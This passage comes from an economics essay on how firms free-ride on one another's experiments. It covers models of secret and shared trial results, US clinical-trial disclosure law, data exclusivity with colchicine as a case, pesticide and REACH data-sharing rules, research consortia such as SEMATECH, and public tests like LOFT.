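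| | Trials before giving up | Chance of discovering a good option | Gain for the two firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public results | 1 | 50% | 1.06 |
| Private results | 2 | 75% | 1.12 |
| Efficient | 2 | 75% | 1.19 |

Secrecy leads to the right number of trials here, but some of the gain is lost because the first firm has to wait to learn the second firm's result.

A firm can also bluff by running another trial after a failure, so that its rival thinks it has succeeded and tries again too. In the example, this is worth doing only at a belief above 0.246, and the first firm's belief has already fallen to 0.23. Renault and colleagues call this threshold the encouragement cut-off. It lies below the belief at which a lone firm stops (0.286 here) and within two failures of the planner's stopping point. No firm runs a trial below it, so each firm stops, at the latest, when its own failures alone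 have brought its belief there. Two firms can therefore run up to twice the efficient number of trials, and n firms could run up to n times that number. If firms don't randomize, the total is never more than two trials short of the efficient number.

Firms can also run too many trials. Suppose the two firms are less patient, valuing income in the next round at half as much as income now, and start at a belief of 0.45. One trial is then efficient, but with private results both firms run one, and their combined gain is 0.42 instead of 0.58 with public results. Very patient firms usually have to randomize, and the lower limit then no longer holds. Renault and colleagues describe one such case, in which the firms run one, two or three trials when two would be efficient.

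### Firms that can talk to each other

In *Strategic experimentation with private payoffs* (Heidhues, Rady and Strack, 2015), firms can tell each other their results but don't have to. If results are public, the firms stop at the same belief as a lone firm, even with a mediator to coordinate them. If results are private and the firms start out optimistic enough, they can reach the efficient outcome. In the 2012 version of the article, the firms run the number of trials a planner would want and only then tell each other whether they have succeeded. Until then, each firm sees only its own failures, so it stays more hopeful than it would if results were public, as in a hidden contest.

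In the running example, delaying publication works if the starting belief is 0.65. The planner would have the five firms run 15 firm-years of trials, or three years each. After three years of its own failures, a firm's belief falls to 0.50, where a trial still carries no expected loss, so the firm has no reason to pause. With immediate publication, the firms would stop after 8.6 firm-years at most. The delay does not hurt the firms, since all of them would use the risky option during those three years whatever the others had found.

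At a starting belief of 0.50, the first failure already makes further trials costly, and the simple plan does not work. Heidhues and colleagues show that, if firms can react quickly, a different plan works from any starting belief. Under this plan, if a firm pauses, the others treat the pause as proof that it has succeeded. They keep using the risky option but stop reporting, so the firm that paused learns nothing more. Renault and colleagues reject such plans because a firm that had succeeded would never pause.

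Honest reporting is easy here because the firms don't compete. A firm that has succeeded loses nothing by telling the others, and one that falsely reported a success would stop hearing useful news.

### What secrecy costs competitors

Akcigit and Liu model rival firms that hide their dead ends from each other, and use figures from the drug industry to estimate the loss from this secrecy. In their model, two firms, one faster than the other, look for a drug that would be worth $1.4 billion but has only a 17% chance of being possible. A firm that finds a dead end switches to a safer project, worth $87 million, without telling its rival.

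Secrecy also makes the slower firm give up too soon. If the drug were possible, the faster firm would probably have announced it by now, so a long silence suggests that it has found a dead end. After three years without news, the slower firm's estimate of the chance that the drug is possible has fallen from 17% to about 6%, and it switches to the safer project. If firms had to publish dead ends, silence would mean only that nobody had found anything.

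| | Firms keep dead ends secret | Firms share everything |
|---|---|---|
| Research time per successful drug | 14.9 firm-years | 11 firm-years |
| Research cost per successful drug | $499 million | $382 million |
| Slower firm's time on a known dead end | 9.6 months | 0 |
| Faster firm's time on a known dead end | 11.4 months | 0 |

Secrecy costs the two firms about 12% of the value they could create together, almost all of it because they repeat each other's dead ends. Even if the safer project brought a net gain of just $1, the firms would still hide their dead ends and lose $19.3 million between them.

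These figures include the benefit of publication but not its cost, because free-riding can't occur in this model. A search ends with either a success or proof of a dead end, and both arrive equally fast. With full sharing, a search that has found nothing yet therefore gives no reason for pessimism, and nobody gains by waiting for a rival because only the winner profits. The case for publication is strongest for proven dead ends, such as a compound shown to be toxic, and weaker for inconclusive failures like those in the running example, where publication discourages trials that would have been worth running.

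### What the American law has achieved

A 2007 US law requires the results of certain clinical trials to be published. According to the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science's *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, it effectively came into force for all trials due to report after January 2018. Results must normally appear on the public register ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the trial's completion. The law doesn't cover Phase 1 trials (the first tests in people) or feasibility studies of devices. Companies can get more time if they have applied to sell the product or expect to soon.

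Compliance is incomplete. The FDA (2026), the American drug regulator, reports that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the rule have no results on the register. In March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA didn't say which years the 29.6% figure covers or how it divides between drugs and devices. Published results are often late too. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found an average time to publication of more than a year.

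The FDA can fine offenders up to $10,000 a day, but Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA nudges sponsors, researchers to publish trial results*, found no fines on its enforcement page for the past five years. The agency does send formal notices, and Russo (2026), in *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs*, reports that the latest went to Duchesnay and Addex in October. Compliance seems better when the regulator asks for a specific study. RAPS's *Study* (2026) reports that companies completed the required post-approval studies for nearly nine in ten drugs and published the vast majority of the results. But those drugs had already been approved, so their makers had less reason to hide results.

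The FDA's commissioner accuses companies of suppressing bad results. Lawyers who spoke to Al-Faruque think that many firms and researchers don't know about the duty or forget the deadline. The European Union has a similar one-year rule and also seldom imposes fines, and French figures partly support the lawyers' view. According to Prescrire's *Will clinical trial registries finally contain all results?* (2026), registers held results within three years for 69% of the private-sector trials completed in France in 2021, but for only 21% of the public-sector ones. If commercial secrecy were the main obstacle, the public sector should have done better than companies.

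It is much harder to tell whether the American law changed the number of trials. Kaplan finds that the number of studies behind each approved drug has fallen steadily since 2016, and that from 2017 the most common number was one. Free-riding on published results would produce this pattern, but the FDA was also becoming more flexible about the evidence it required, which could explain the fall by itself. A better test would compare the kinds of trial the law covers with the exempt Phase 1 trials, before and after 2018, in fields where several companies were working on similar drugs. Any effect might be small, because results are missing and there have been few penalties.

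The exemption for Phase 1 trials works against avoiding duplication. Companies find out in early trials that a compound is toxic, and rivals working on similar compounds would gain most from knowing this. But companies would presumably resist publishing these results more than any others, because they reveal what a company is working on years before a product exists.

### Designing a better rule

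The first choice is which results to publish. Firms should publish proven dead ends immediately, but there is a case for holding back inconclusive failures. However, somebody has to decide which failures are which, and a company that wants to keep a failure quiet will call it inconclusive.

The timing could follow the plan of Heidhues and colleagues, with one publication date for all trials of the same option. The American deadline runs from the end of each trial, so early failures can become public while rivals are still deciding whether to begin. A common date would keep rivals working, but in medicine I don't think it is acceptable to delay results when doctors need them or when new volunteers would be exposed to a treatment that has already failed. A common date makes more sense for seeds or industrial processes, where the delay costs money but doesn't harm anyone's health.

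Access to the results could also be limited to firms that have completed an agreed number of trials themselves, which would make waiting unattractive. This would fail in the running example, because an excluded firm could infer how the trials went from whether the others kept using the risky option. It would work better when the results contain details that a firm can't guess from its rivals' behaviour, such as the right dose. A regulator could instead collect all results in confidence and warn only a firm about to repeat an approach that has already failed, so firms that heard nothing would have a reason to stay hopeful.

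The last choice is whether to pay firms for disclosure. If firms must disclose without payment, one that discovers a dead end bears the whole cost of the search and also loses its lead over its rivals, so it has less reason to search. Akcigit and Liu propose a mediator to whom either firm can report a proven dead end in return for payment from the other. The payment must be large enough that neither firm gains by reporting late or by leaving the scheme with its secret. Both firms must also prefer joining to competing in secret. If the safer project brings a net gain of $10 million, the cheapest scheme pays the slower firm $4.7 million for a report and the faster one $1.8 million, and it recovers losses of $22 million. The slower firm needs a larger payment because its report brings a stronger competitor to the safer project.

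A fine of $10,000 a day for hiding a result would come to about $3.7 million a year, which is of the same order as these payments. Fines might therefore be enough to get results published if the regulator collected them, but they wouldn't make up for the lost reward for running the trial. Exclusive rights over the published data could make up for it without firms having to pay each other.

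## Exclusive rights over trial data

Regulators of drugs and pesticides grant a firm data exclusivity over its trial results for a fixed number of years, even if the firm has to publish them. During that time, rivals may read the results and use them to plan their own research, but the regulator won't approve a rival's product based on them.

Data exclusivity, unlike secrecy, can protect results that are public. It covers evidence rather than an invention. A patent holder can stop anyone from selling the invention, but data exclusivity doesn't stop a rival that runs its own trials from selling the same drug. The right starts at approval, so long trials don't shorten it, and an old substance that can no longer be patented may still qualify.

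### The case for the right

Proving that a drug is safe and effective takes expensive trials. A copy contains the same substance, so the regulator can approve it on the original's trials plus a small study showing that the body absorbs both in the same way. The copier has no large trials to pay for, so it can charge little more than the cost of production. Competition pushes the original's price down too, so its maker never earns back what the trials cost, and a firm that foresees this doesn't run them.

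The argument for exclusive rights is weakest where something else, such as a patent, already holds off competition. A regulator could also prevent free-riding by making every firm repeat the trials, but that would waste money and give some patients a placebo when doctors already know that a treatment works.

Suppose the five firms needed a regulator's approval to use the risky option permanently, and one firm's success supplied the evidence. If that firm had exclusive rights over its data for ten years, the other four would have to wait or buy its permission. Switching is worth 10 to each of them now but only 3.7 in ten years, so each would pay up to 6.3 to switch immediately. The successful firm would gain 25 by selling permission to all four, on top of its own 10. With that prospect, a firm would keep running trials until the belief fell to 0.11 instead of 1/4. Firms would also have less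 reason to wait for a rival to succeed, since a rival's success would be worth only 3.7 to each of them.

| Length of the right | Firm-years of trials before giving up, if the finder sells permission | Value of a success to the five firms, if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 | 50 |
| 3 years | 8.1 | 40 |
| 5 years | 9.1 | 34 |
| 8 years | 10.0 | 28 |
| 12 years | 10.8 | 22 |
| Forever | 12.0 | 10 |

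The first few years of exclusivity have the largest effect. Three years close 40% of the gap between the lone firm's 5.5 firm-years and the efficient 12. The last column matters because firms that compete for customers often refuse to sell permission.

Exclusive rights over trial data reward only data that lead to an approval, so others still learn from failed trials for free. The rights also have no effect where nobody needs approval, as when a farmer copies her neighbour's method.

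### The rules for drugs

| Right | Length | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| US, new active substance | 5 years | Applications that rely on the data (a copier that challenges a patent may apply after 4) |
| US, new trials of a known substance | 3 years | Approval of copies for the use or change that the trials supported |
| US, biological medicine | 12 years | Approval of copies, and for the first 4 years even applications |
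| US, rare disease | 7 years | Approval of the same drug for the same use |
| US, studies in children | 6 months | Added to the drug's existing patents and exclusivities |
| EU, new medicine | 8 years, then 1 | Applications that rely on the data, then sales of copies |
| EU, new use of an old medicine | 4 years | Reliance on the data for that use |

The American right for rare-disease drugs is stronger than data exclusivity because it generally blocks even a rival that has run its own trials. The three-year right requires new clinical trials that the company paid for and that were essential to approval.

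The six extra months of exclusivity for studies in children come closest to paying for information itself. A company earns them by completing the studies that the FDA requested, even if the drug turns out not to work in children. But the size of the reward doesn't depend on what the studies cost or how much they taught. Six months are worth $500 million in sales for a drug that sells $1 billion a year, and $5 million for one that sells $10 million.

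The European Union's new pharmaceutical laws appeared in the Official Journal on 3 December 2026 and enter into force on 23 December, with most provisions applying from December 2028, according to EPTRI's *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026). The law firm CMS compares the old and new periods in *EU Pharma Package*. Today a company gets eight years of data protection, then two years of market protection, during which the regulator may approve copies but nobody may sell them. A significant new use adds a year. In 2023 the European Commission proposed cutting data protection to six years, which the industry resisted. The final rules keep it at eight years but cut basic market protection to one year.

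A company can earn the lost year back by showing that the medicine meets an unmet medical need. For a new substance, it can also do so by testing the medicine against a relevant existing treatment and either applying in the EU no more than 90 days after its first application elsewhere or running the trials in more than one member state. A new use with a significant clinical benefit still adds another year, for a maximum of eleven. Rewarding comparisons with existing treatments is good for learning, because placebo trials don't show doctors which of two drugs to prescribe.

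A voucher can extend data protection by one year, to a twelfth. The maker of a priority antimicrobial receives the voucher and can use it on another of its medicines or sell it to another company. A company that buys the voucher can't use it on a medicine that sold more than €490 million in the EU in any of its first four years. The voucher is a prize for the antimicrobial's maker, and the buyers of an unrelated medicine pay for it by going an extra year without cheap copies.

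### Colchicine

People have taken colchicine, originally a plant extract, for gout for centuries. Until 2009, several American companies sold it for about 9 cents a pill. They sold it without FDA approval because it had been on the market since before the modern rules. None of them had a reason to pay for a modern trial, because the results would help the others equally.

URL Pharma ran a trial of colchicine in which 184 patients with a gout attack received a high dose, a low dose or a placebo. About 38% of those on the low dose got substantial pain relief within a day, compared with 33% on the high dose and 16% on the placebo. Diarrhoea affected 23% of the low-dose group and 77% of the high-dose group. The company also studied dangerous interactions with other drugs. In 2009 the FDA approved its version, Colcrys, with three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean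 fever, a rare inherited disease. The price rose to $4.85 a pill. In 2010 the FDA ordered the unapproved versions off the market.

At these prices, the yearly cost for someone taking two pills a day rose from $66 to about $3,500. If the trials cost $20 million, which is a guess, the increase would have repaid that after fewer than 6,000 people had taken the drug for a year. Around eight million people in the country had gout.

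The trial was useful because it showed doctors who had given high doses for decades that they were causing diarrhoea for no benefit. But European guidelines already suggested that low doses might be enough, so the trial mainly confirmed a reasonable suspicion. The longest exclusivity, for the fever, did not reward any new trial of the drug's effect on that disease, since the evidence came from small studies that others had published.

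Data exclusivity caused only part of the price increase. It stopped new copies from getting approval, but the old unapproved pills could have stayed on sale for 9 cents if the FDA had not removed them. Combining exclusivity with their removal was a mistake, because exclusivity is a modest right while old versions remain on sale but becomes a monopoly over the whole drug when they disappear.

The EU's four-year right for old medicines avoids part of this problem. It requires studies that show a significant clinical benefit in a use the EU has not previously authorised, so gout would not have counted for colchicine. A company can get the right only once per medicine, and the medicine must either have had no earlier data protection or be at least 25 years past its first approval. But exclusive rights for old drugs still tend to be worth either too much or too little. Under the EU's right, the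 older versions stay on sale, and if doctors prescribe them for the new use too, the company that ran the trials earns very little.

### Pesticides: exclusivity, then payment

American pesticide law combines an exclusive right with a right to be paid. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Pesticide Registration Manual* sets out the terms. For ten years after the first registration of a new active ingredient, no other company may rely on the data behind it without permission. After that, a rival may rely on the data without permission if it offers to pay. The duty to pay lasts until 15 years after the original company submitted the data, so a company that submitted its data a year before registration gets ten years of exclusivity and then about four of compensation. For other data that the agency needs to keep a product registered, the company gets 15 years of compensation but no exclusivity.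 Once all the periods end, anyone can use the data for free.

Companies can extend the exclusive period by testing a pesticide on minor uses, such as crops grown on too small a scale to justify the effort otherwise. Every three such uses add a year, up to three years. The agency can revoke the extension if the company doesn't market the product for those uses.

The rival can get its registration before the two companies agree on a price. If they can't agree, an arbitrator sets it, and they split the arbitrator's fee. Courts can review the decision only for fraud, misrepresentation or other misconduct. A rival that refuses to take part or to pay the award can lose its registration. The Supreme Court upheld binding arbitration in 1985. ELR's *Cheminova A/S v. Griffin L.L.C* (2002) summarizes a ruling that a data owner can enforce an award in court.

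The amount owed is hard to determine because the statute contains no formula. A rival will argue for a share of what the tests cost, while the data owner will argue for a share of what early entry is worth. In 1983, arbitrators ordered the chemical company PPG, which had relied on Stauffer's data for a herbicide, to pay half the cost of the data plus a royalty on its sales. Companies disagreed sharply at the time about the right standard, and because they can settle in private, there are few public amounts to guide negotiations.

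The choice of standard determines whether anyone will run risky trials. Suppose a trial costs 12 and has a one-in-three chance of success, and a success is worth 10 to each of the five firms. The trial is worth running because the group's expected benefit is 16.7. If the firms split the cost equally, but only when the trial succeeds, the firm that ran it receives 2.4 from each of the others. Its expected return is then (10 + 9.6)/3 = 6.5, which doesn't cover the 12. To break even, it needs 6.5 from each rival after a success, nearly three times an equal share, because on average two trials fail for each one that succeeds. The rivals would still gain 3.5 each. A royalty like Stauffer's can supply the difference between an equal share and the payment needed to break even.

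### Chemicals: a duty to share

REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals, gives the first firm to test a substance no exclusive period. Any company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data. Before testing on vertebrate animals, the company must ask the European Chemicals Agency whether the data already exist. If they do, it must request them instead of repeating the test, and the owner must share them in return for a fair share of the cost. If the two sides can't agree, the agency can let the newcomer refer to the data anyway, and the owner can claim a share of the cost in a national court. After 12 years, other registrants can use registration data for free.

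When four companies have split a test that cost 100, each has paid 25. If a fifth joins, it pays 20 and each of the others gets 5 back. Splitting the cost works here because REACH requires the test. A company can avoid paying only by staying out of the market or waiting 12 years, and a test that finds a hazard still counts as data, so there are no failures to pay for. Splitting the cost fails for the risky trial above because nobody obliges the five firms to try the risky option, and companies that share costs by agreement must first agree to run the trial.

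### Excluding rivals or charging them

An exclusive right earns its owner money by letting it charge more, so some people go without the product. Suppose 100 people might each buy a treatment once a year, the most each would pay is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and production costs next to nothing. A firm with exclusive rights charges 50, sells to 50 people and earns 2,500 a year. The other 50 go without a treatment worth 25 to them on average, a loss of 1,250 a year. If any firm could instead sell the treatment by paying the data owner 20 per sale, competition would bring the price down to about 20, 80 people would buy, and the owner would get 1,600 a year. The loss to the 20 people who go without would be 200 a year.

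| | Exclusive right for 5 years | Royalty for 9½ years |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 50 | 20 |
| Value to the data owner today | 9,800 | 9,800 |
| Loss to people who go without | 4,900 | 1,200 |

The royalty gives the owner the same incentive to run the trial at a quarter of the loss, because a small price increase shuts out few people, and the people it shuts out wanted the treatment least. The comparison is weaker for drugs if insurers pay most of the bill, because a high price then stops fewer patients from buying and raises premiums instead.

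For colchicine, a royalty would probably have been much better than exclusive rights. If Americans bought 50 million pills a year, a royalty of 10 cents a pill would have repaid a $20 million trial in four years, ignoring interest, and a pill would have sold for 19 cents instead of $4.85. The FDA would not have had to choose between unapproved pills and a monopoly, because the other manufacturers could have stayed on the market by paying the royalty.

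A large advantage of an exclusive right is that nobody has to calculate a payment. A drug that helps many people earns a lot, and the prospect of large profits also compensates firms for the candidates that fail. An arbitrator who sees only the cost of the successful trial will set the payment too low, and firms that expect this will stop running risky trials. When a new drug follows many expensive failures, it is hard to see how an arbitrator would work out the right payment. The calculation is manageable for an old substance, where the trial is modest and its cost easy to document, and an exclusive right is hard to justify there.

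There is little direct evidence on which right produces more trials. Pesticide companies have kept testing new ingredients since Congress created the current system in 1978, but they also get ten years of exclusivity first, so their behaviour can't show what compensation would achieve alone. REACH shows that firms can share costs when the law makes them test, but it is weak evidence about voluntary trials. The reformed EU rules may offer a better test from 2028. If companies start comparing their drugs with existing treatments more often to regain the year they lost, that would show how many extra trials result from a year of protection. Regaining the year also depends on where companies apply and run their trials, so researchers would have to separate the effects of those conditions.

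## Joint trials and public test programmes

Under exclusive rights, each firm decides for itself whether to run a trial. The five firms could instead let one body decide, either a consortium they own together or a public laboratory. A body that counts all five firms' gains will make the same choice as the planner.

Suppose the firms sign a contract to run trials together, share the costs equally and vote on when to stop. Because they are identical, the same plan is best for each. They vote to run trials at full speed until the belief falls to 1/12, and each earns the equivalent of 1.36 a year. The gain comes from the joint commitment. The firms in the running example already see one another's results, so if each member of the consortium could choose its own number of trials, each would still earn 1.22.

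### When joint research means more research

Cooperation does not always lead to more research. The standard account of when it does comes from d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*. Two firms sell the same product. Each first chooses how much research to do and then how much to produce. Research that lowers a firm's own unit cost by *x* also leaks out and lowers its rival's by β*x*, where β is between 0 and 1. Write *a* for the price at which nobody would buy, *A* for the unit cost without research and *b* for how fast the price falls as the firms sell more. Firm *i* then produces

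$$q_i = \frac{(a-A) + (2-\beta)x_i + (2\beta-1)x_j}{3b}$$

The last term is the effect of the rival's research on firm *i*. That research lowers firm *i*'s cost but also makes the rival a tougher competitor. If β is above 1/2, the first effect is larger, and each firm's research helps the other. A firm deciding alone ignores that benefit and does too little research, so the two do more when they decide together. If β is below 1/2, each firm's research hurts the other, and they do less when they decide together.

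The table applies the article's formulas with *a* = 200, *A* = 100, *b* = 1 and a research cost of 2*x*² per firm.

| Arrangement | Research per firm, β = 0.2 | Total output, β = 0.2 | Research per firm, β = 0.8 | Total output, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals in everything | 11.4 | 75.8 | 7.6 | 75.8 |
| Joint research, separate sales | 7.2 | 72.5 | 12.2 | 81.3 |
| Joint research and joint sales | 8.2 | 54.9 | 14.1 | 62.7 |
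| Best for society | 18.3 | 122.0 | 37.8 | 168.1 |

Even with large spillovers, joint research falls far short of the best amount, because the firms still ignore what their customers gain.

In an erratum to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) discuss what determines the spillover rate β. Results leak more from basic research than from developing a specific product, and they are easier to copy when products are standardized. This favours joint work at an early stage, when firms also know least about whether an idea will work.

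Firms can share research results, set their budgets jointly, do both or do neither. Kamien, Muller and Zang (1992) compared these four combinations. According to Flamm and Wang's (2003) summary of such models in *SEMATECH Revisited*, firms end up with the most useful knowledge if they share everything and set budgets jointly. They end up with the least if they share everything but set budgets separately, because research then gives no firm an edge and each can rely on the others' spending. Kamien and Zang (1993), in *Competing Research Joint Ventures*, add that sharing everything and setting budgets jointly also brings the lowest prices and highest profits of the four combinations. In some circumstances, though, they find that two competing ventures would lower prices further than one.

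### When nobody knows whether the project will work

These models assume that research always succeeds. Besanko and Wu (2013) compare competition with cooperation when a project may be impossible, using a set-up like that of Keller and colleagues. The result depends on whether a firm gains or loses when a rival makes the breakthrough.

In the example used for matching subsidies, a success is worth 10 to the firm that achieves it and 5 to each of its four rivals. A consortium values a success at 30 and continues until the belief falls to 1/12, while competing firms stop at 1/4. If each rival instead loses 1 because customers leave it, a consortium values a success at only 6 and stops at 0.42. Starting from even odds, it would run 1.7 firm-years of research, while competing firms would run at least 5.5. If customers gain 20 from a success, the consortium stops too early, because the project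 is worth pursuing until the belief falls below 0.1.

Competing firms can also experiment too much when one firm's success causes losses for its rivals. Das and Klein (2020), in *Do Stronger Patents Lead to Faster Innovation?*, describe this as Besanko and Wu's main result for that case. A firm that fears a rival's success has a reason to try to succeed first, even when the project no longer looks worth its cost.

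The firms can remove both distortions by agreeing beforehand how to split the income from a success. Wu (2023), in *Sharing Credit for Joint Research*, proves that the split is efficient when each losing firm gets exactly what its capacity would have earned elsewhere. In the running example, the five firms together earn 10 a year after a success. If they split it equally, each gets 2 and would rather let another firm do the work. If the winner takes all 10, the losers forfeit the safe income they had, so every firm experiments for too long. The efficient contract gives each loser 1 a year and the winner 6.

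A loser is then no better or worse off when a rival succeeds, so it has no reason to wait or race. The winner gains 50 in present value, which is what the success is worth to the whole group. An outside prize of 40 gives the winner the same amount, but each loser still gets a free gain of 10, so it has a reason to hold back. The contract also works if the firms can't see one another's effort. If they can't tell who made the breakthrough, they can base the split on who was working when it came, and equal effort then earns equal shares.

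Wu's contract works for firms of different sizes but not for firms of different ability, because no single winner's bonus suits them all. Das and Klein model a consortium of unequally able firms. Suppose two firms seek the same breakthrough, and an established method finds it at a rate of 0.1 a year. A new method, if it is good, finds it at a rate of 0.4 for the stronger firm and 0.2 for the weaker one. When the firms put the chance that the new method is good at 1/2, the weaker firm does equally well with either method. A consortium that maximizes joint profit takes it off the new method before that point, because the weaker firm's failures would lead the stronger firm to give up sooner. On average, the breakthrough then comes later than if each firm had used whichever method gave it the better chance. If the two firms are equally able, cooperation changes nothing in this model.

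### Staying out and copying

A firm can do even better by refusing to join a consortium and copying it after a success. The table shows this for the running example when an outsider uses the safe option until the consortium succeeds. Members count only their own gains, so a smaller consortium also stops earlier.

| Members | Belief at which they stop | Firm-years before giving up | Yearly income of a member | Yearly income of an outsider |
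|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.083 | 12.0 | 1.36 | – |
| 4 | 0.100 | 11.0 | 1.34 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 9.7 | 1.31 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 0.167 | 8.0 | 1.27 | 1.35 |

A member of the full consortium earns 1.36 and would earn 1.41 by leaving. The next two firms to leave would also gain.

The firms could agree that the contract takes effect only if all five sign. A firm that refuses then gets the 1.22 of the Markov equilibrium, so it signs. But the other four would have to give up 1.34 a year to carry out that threat. Renegotiation weakens punishments in the same way.

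Members could also keep their discoveries to themselves for a while. An outsider that had to wait about fifteen and a half months after a success before using the risky option would do no better than a member. To impose this delay, members need something they can withhold, such as equipment or a licence.

The most capable firms are probably the hardest to recruit, because they bring the most knowledge and learn the least. Splitting costs equally does not compensate them for this difference.

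### SEMATECH

In 1987, fourteen American semiconductor companies that were losing ground to Japanese rivals formed SEMATECH to improve chip manufacturing. Its budget was about $200 million a year, and the Department of Defense paid roughly half. To limit free-riding, SEMATECH required every member to contribute 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million (Irwin and Klenow 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Irwin and Klenow expect that members would have paid next to nothing without the minimum. Members also sent engineers to SEMATECH's site in Austin for six to thirty months.

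At first, equipment makers had to wait a year before selling non-members machines developed with SEMATECH's help, and only members could license its knowledge for the first two years. In the running example, a delay about that long is needed to make staying out unattractive. But non-members and equipment makers objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped both rules.

Three members left in 1992 and 1993, complaining that the consortium had shifted from developing manufacturing processes to giving grants to equipment makers. Smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers. The cap on dues made membership relatively cheap for the largest firms, which also reputedly had more say in the research.

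Irwin and Klenow used the SEMATECH consortium to test whether members' research spending rises, because a consortium commits them to research they would otherwise leave to one another, or falls, because it mainly saves them from repeating the same work. They compared 71 American firms, six of them members, between 1970 and 1993, controlling for permanent differences between firms and industry-wide changes in each year. Membership was associated with a fall in research spending of about 1.4% of sales, which came to about $300 million a year, or 9% of the industry's research spending. They concluded that avoiding repeated work explained more than commitment did.

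The estimate is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the results. Two sets of results were swapped in the published table, and one effect reported as −1.04 percentage points should have been −0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms did not make semiconductors. After adding firms and extending the data to 1998, Flamm and Wang still find signs that members spent less, but the estimates are imprecise and change with the sample and method.

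Flamm and Wang also reject the inference. Firms that commit to joint research cut back when spillovers are small, as in the left half of the earlier table, so a fall in spending isn't evidence of why they joined. SEMATECH's members kept paying after the federal money ended in 1996, and paid more than before, which is better evidence that it was useful to them.

SEMATECH is weak evidence either way about free-riding on uncertain trials. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80% of its research money went to projects expected to produce usable results within one to three years. Nobody seriously doubted that smaller circuits were possible, and the companies mostly needed to achieve them at a lower cost.

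### Collusion and the law

Rivals who meet to plan research can also discuss prices. In the earlier example with large spillovers, firms that add joint sales to joint research do somewhat more research, but their output falls from 81 to 63, which hurts customers.

In the United States, the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 requires courts to weigh a joint research venture's benefits against its harm to competition instead of treating it as automatically illegal. A venture that notifies the antitrust authorities is also liable only for actual damages, rather than the usual triple damages, if it loses an antitrust lawsuit. Congress extended these protections to joint production in 1993, but they do not cover agreements on prices.

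Some firms seem to have used joint research ventures as cover for collusion. The economist Michelle Sovinsky studied a policy change that made collusion less attractive but left the ventures' research benefits as they were. Afterwards, the probability of joining a venture fell by 41% among computer and semiconductor makers, 34% in telecommunications and 33% in petroleum refining. If firms had joined only for the research, the change should have made no difference. But a firm may have wanted both research and collusion, and decided against joining once collusion became less attractive, so the result doesn't show that a third of the ventures were cartels.

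Collusion would also undo the saving in matching subsidies that Besanko and colleagues found for consortia.

### What a public laboratory adds

A public laboratory avoids the problem of outsiders, since taxpayers finance it whether or not they use the results. But firms respond to its findings by running fewer trials themselves.

In the running example, private firms stop when their belief falls to 1/4, which happens after 5.5 firm-years of trials without a success, no matter who ran the trials. If the laboratory runs three of those firm-years, the firms run only 2.5 more.

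| Public firm-years, run first | Private firm-years afterwards | Total | Chance of discovering a good option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 5.5 | 0 | 5.5 | 67% |
| 8 | 0 | 8 | 80% |
| 12 | 0 | 12 | 91% |

The first 5.5 firm-years of public trials add nothing to the total amount of experimentation. Public trials add to it only if they continue after the probability of success falls below 1/4, when every private firm has given up and the laboratory will probably fail. A minister who judges the laboratory by its successes will therefore close it just when its trials would start to add to the total.

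Replacing private trials can be worthwhile because firms run them so slowly on their own. If the firms share the net cost of a laboratory that has the capacity of five firms, each earns 1.30 a year instead of 1.22, or 1.36 if the laboratory continues testing down to 1/12.

Crowding-out gets worse when firms expect the laboratory to continue. Suppose a laboratory the size of one firm will run trials until the belief falls to 1/12, whatever the firms do. At a belief of 0.35, a firm's own trials would cost it 0.30 and bring it only 0.22, because the laboratory may well find the answer anyway. No firm runs trials once the belief is below 0.38, so the laboratory has to run about 9.5 of the 12 firm-years itself. The laboratory could reduce this effect by promising to start only when the firms' own trials have brought the belief down to 1/4, since a firm that waited would then also delay the laboratory.

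The strongest case for public trials is where there is nothing to crowd out, because no firm would run them at any belief.

### Reactor accidents on purpose

Every company that built or ran nuclear reactors would gain from knowing what happens in a severe accident, but none wanted to wreck a reactor to find out. The US Atomic Energy Commission did so for them at a remote site in Idaho.

In 1953 and 1954, engineers from Argonne National Laboratory ran a small reactor called BORAX-I in the open air. They repeatedly ejected a control rod to make the chain reaction surge. Steam from the boiling water slowed the reaction and the reactor shut itself down, though many engineers had expected boiling to make a reactor unstable. These results helped lead to commercial boiling-water reactors.

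In July 1954 the engineers ejected the rod far enough to destroy the reactor. The surge released much more energy than they had predicted, melted most of the fuel and blew the reactor apart. The test was useful because it showed where the self-protection ended, but it did not prevent a similar accident in 1961, when somebody pulled the central control rod of a small army reactor at the same site too far out by hand. The explosion killed all three men present.

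The Loss-of-Fluid Test, or LOFT, tested whether a reactor's emergency cooling would work if a large pipe broke. Reactor makers relied on computer models, and in tests on a small mock-up around 1970, much of the emergency water had escaped through the break. LOFT used a working 50-megawatt reactor, about a sixtieth as powerful as a commercial one. In December 1978 its operators opened a simulated break while the core was running. The emergency cooling worked, and the fuel stayed hundreds of degrees below the legal limit of about 1,200°C. The operators had run several dozen tests by 1985. A group of countries organized by the OECD paid for the last ones, including one that deliberately melted part of the fuel.

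Both programmes produced information that no company would have paid for. But LOFT was very late. The government had begun planning it in the early 1960s and then changed its purpose, and by the first nuclear test about 70 commercial reactors were running in the United States. If the cooling had failed in the test, the owners of those reactors would have found out only after paying for them.

### The RECOVERY trial

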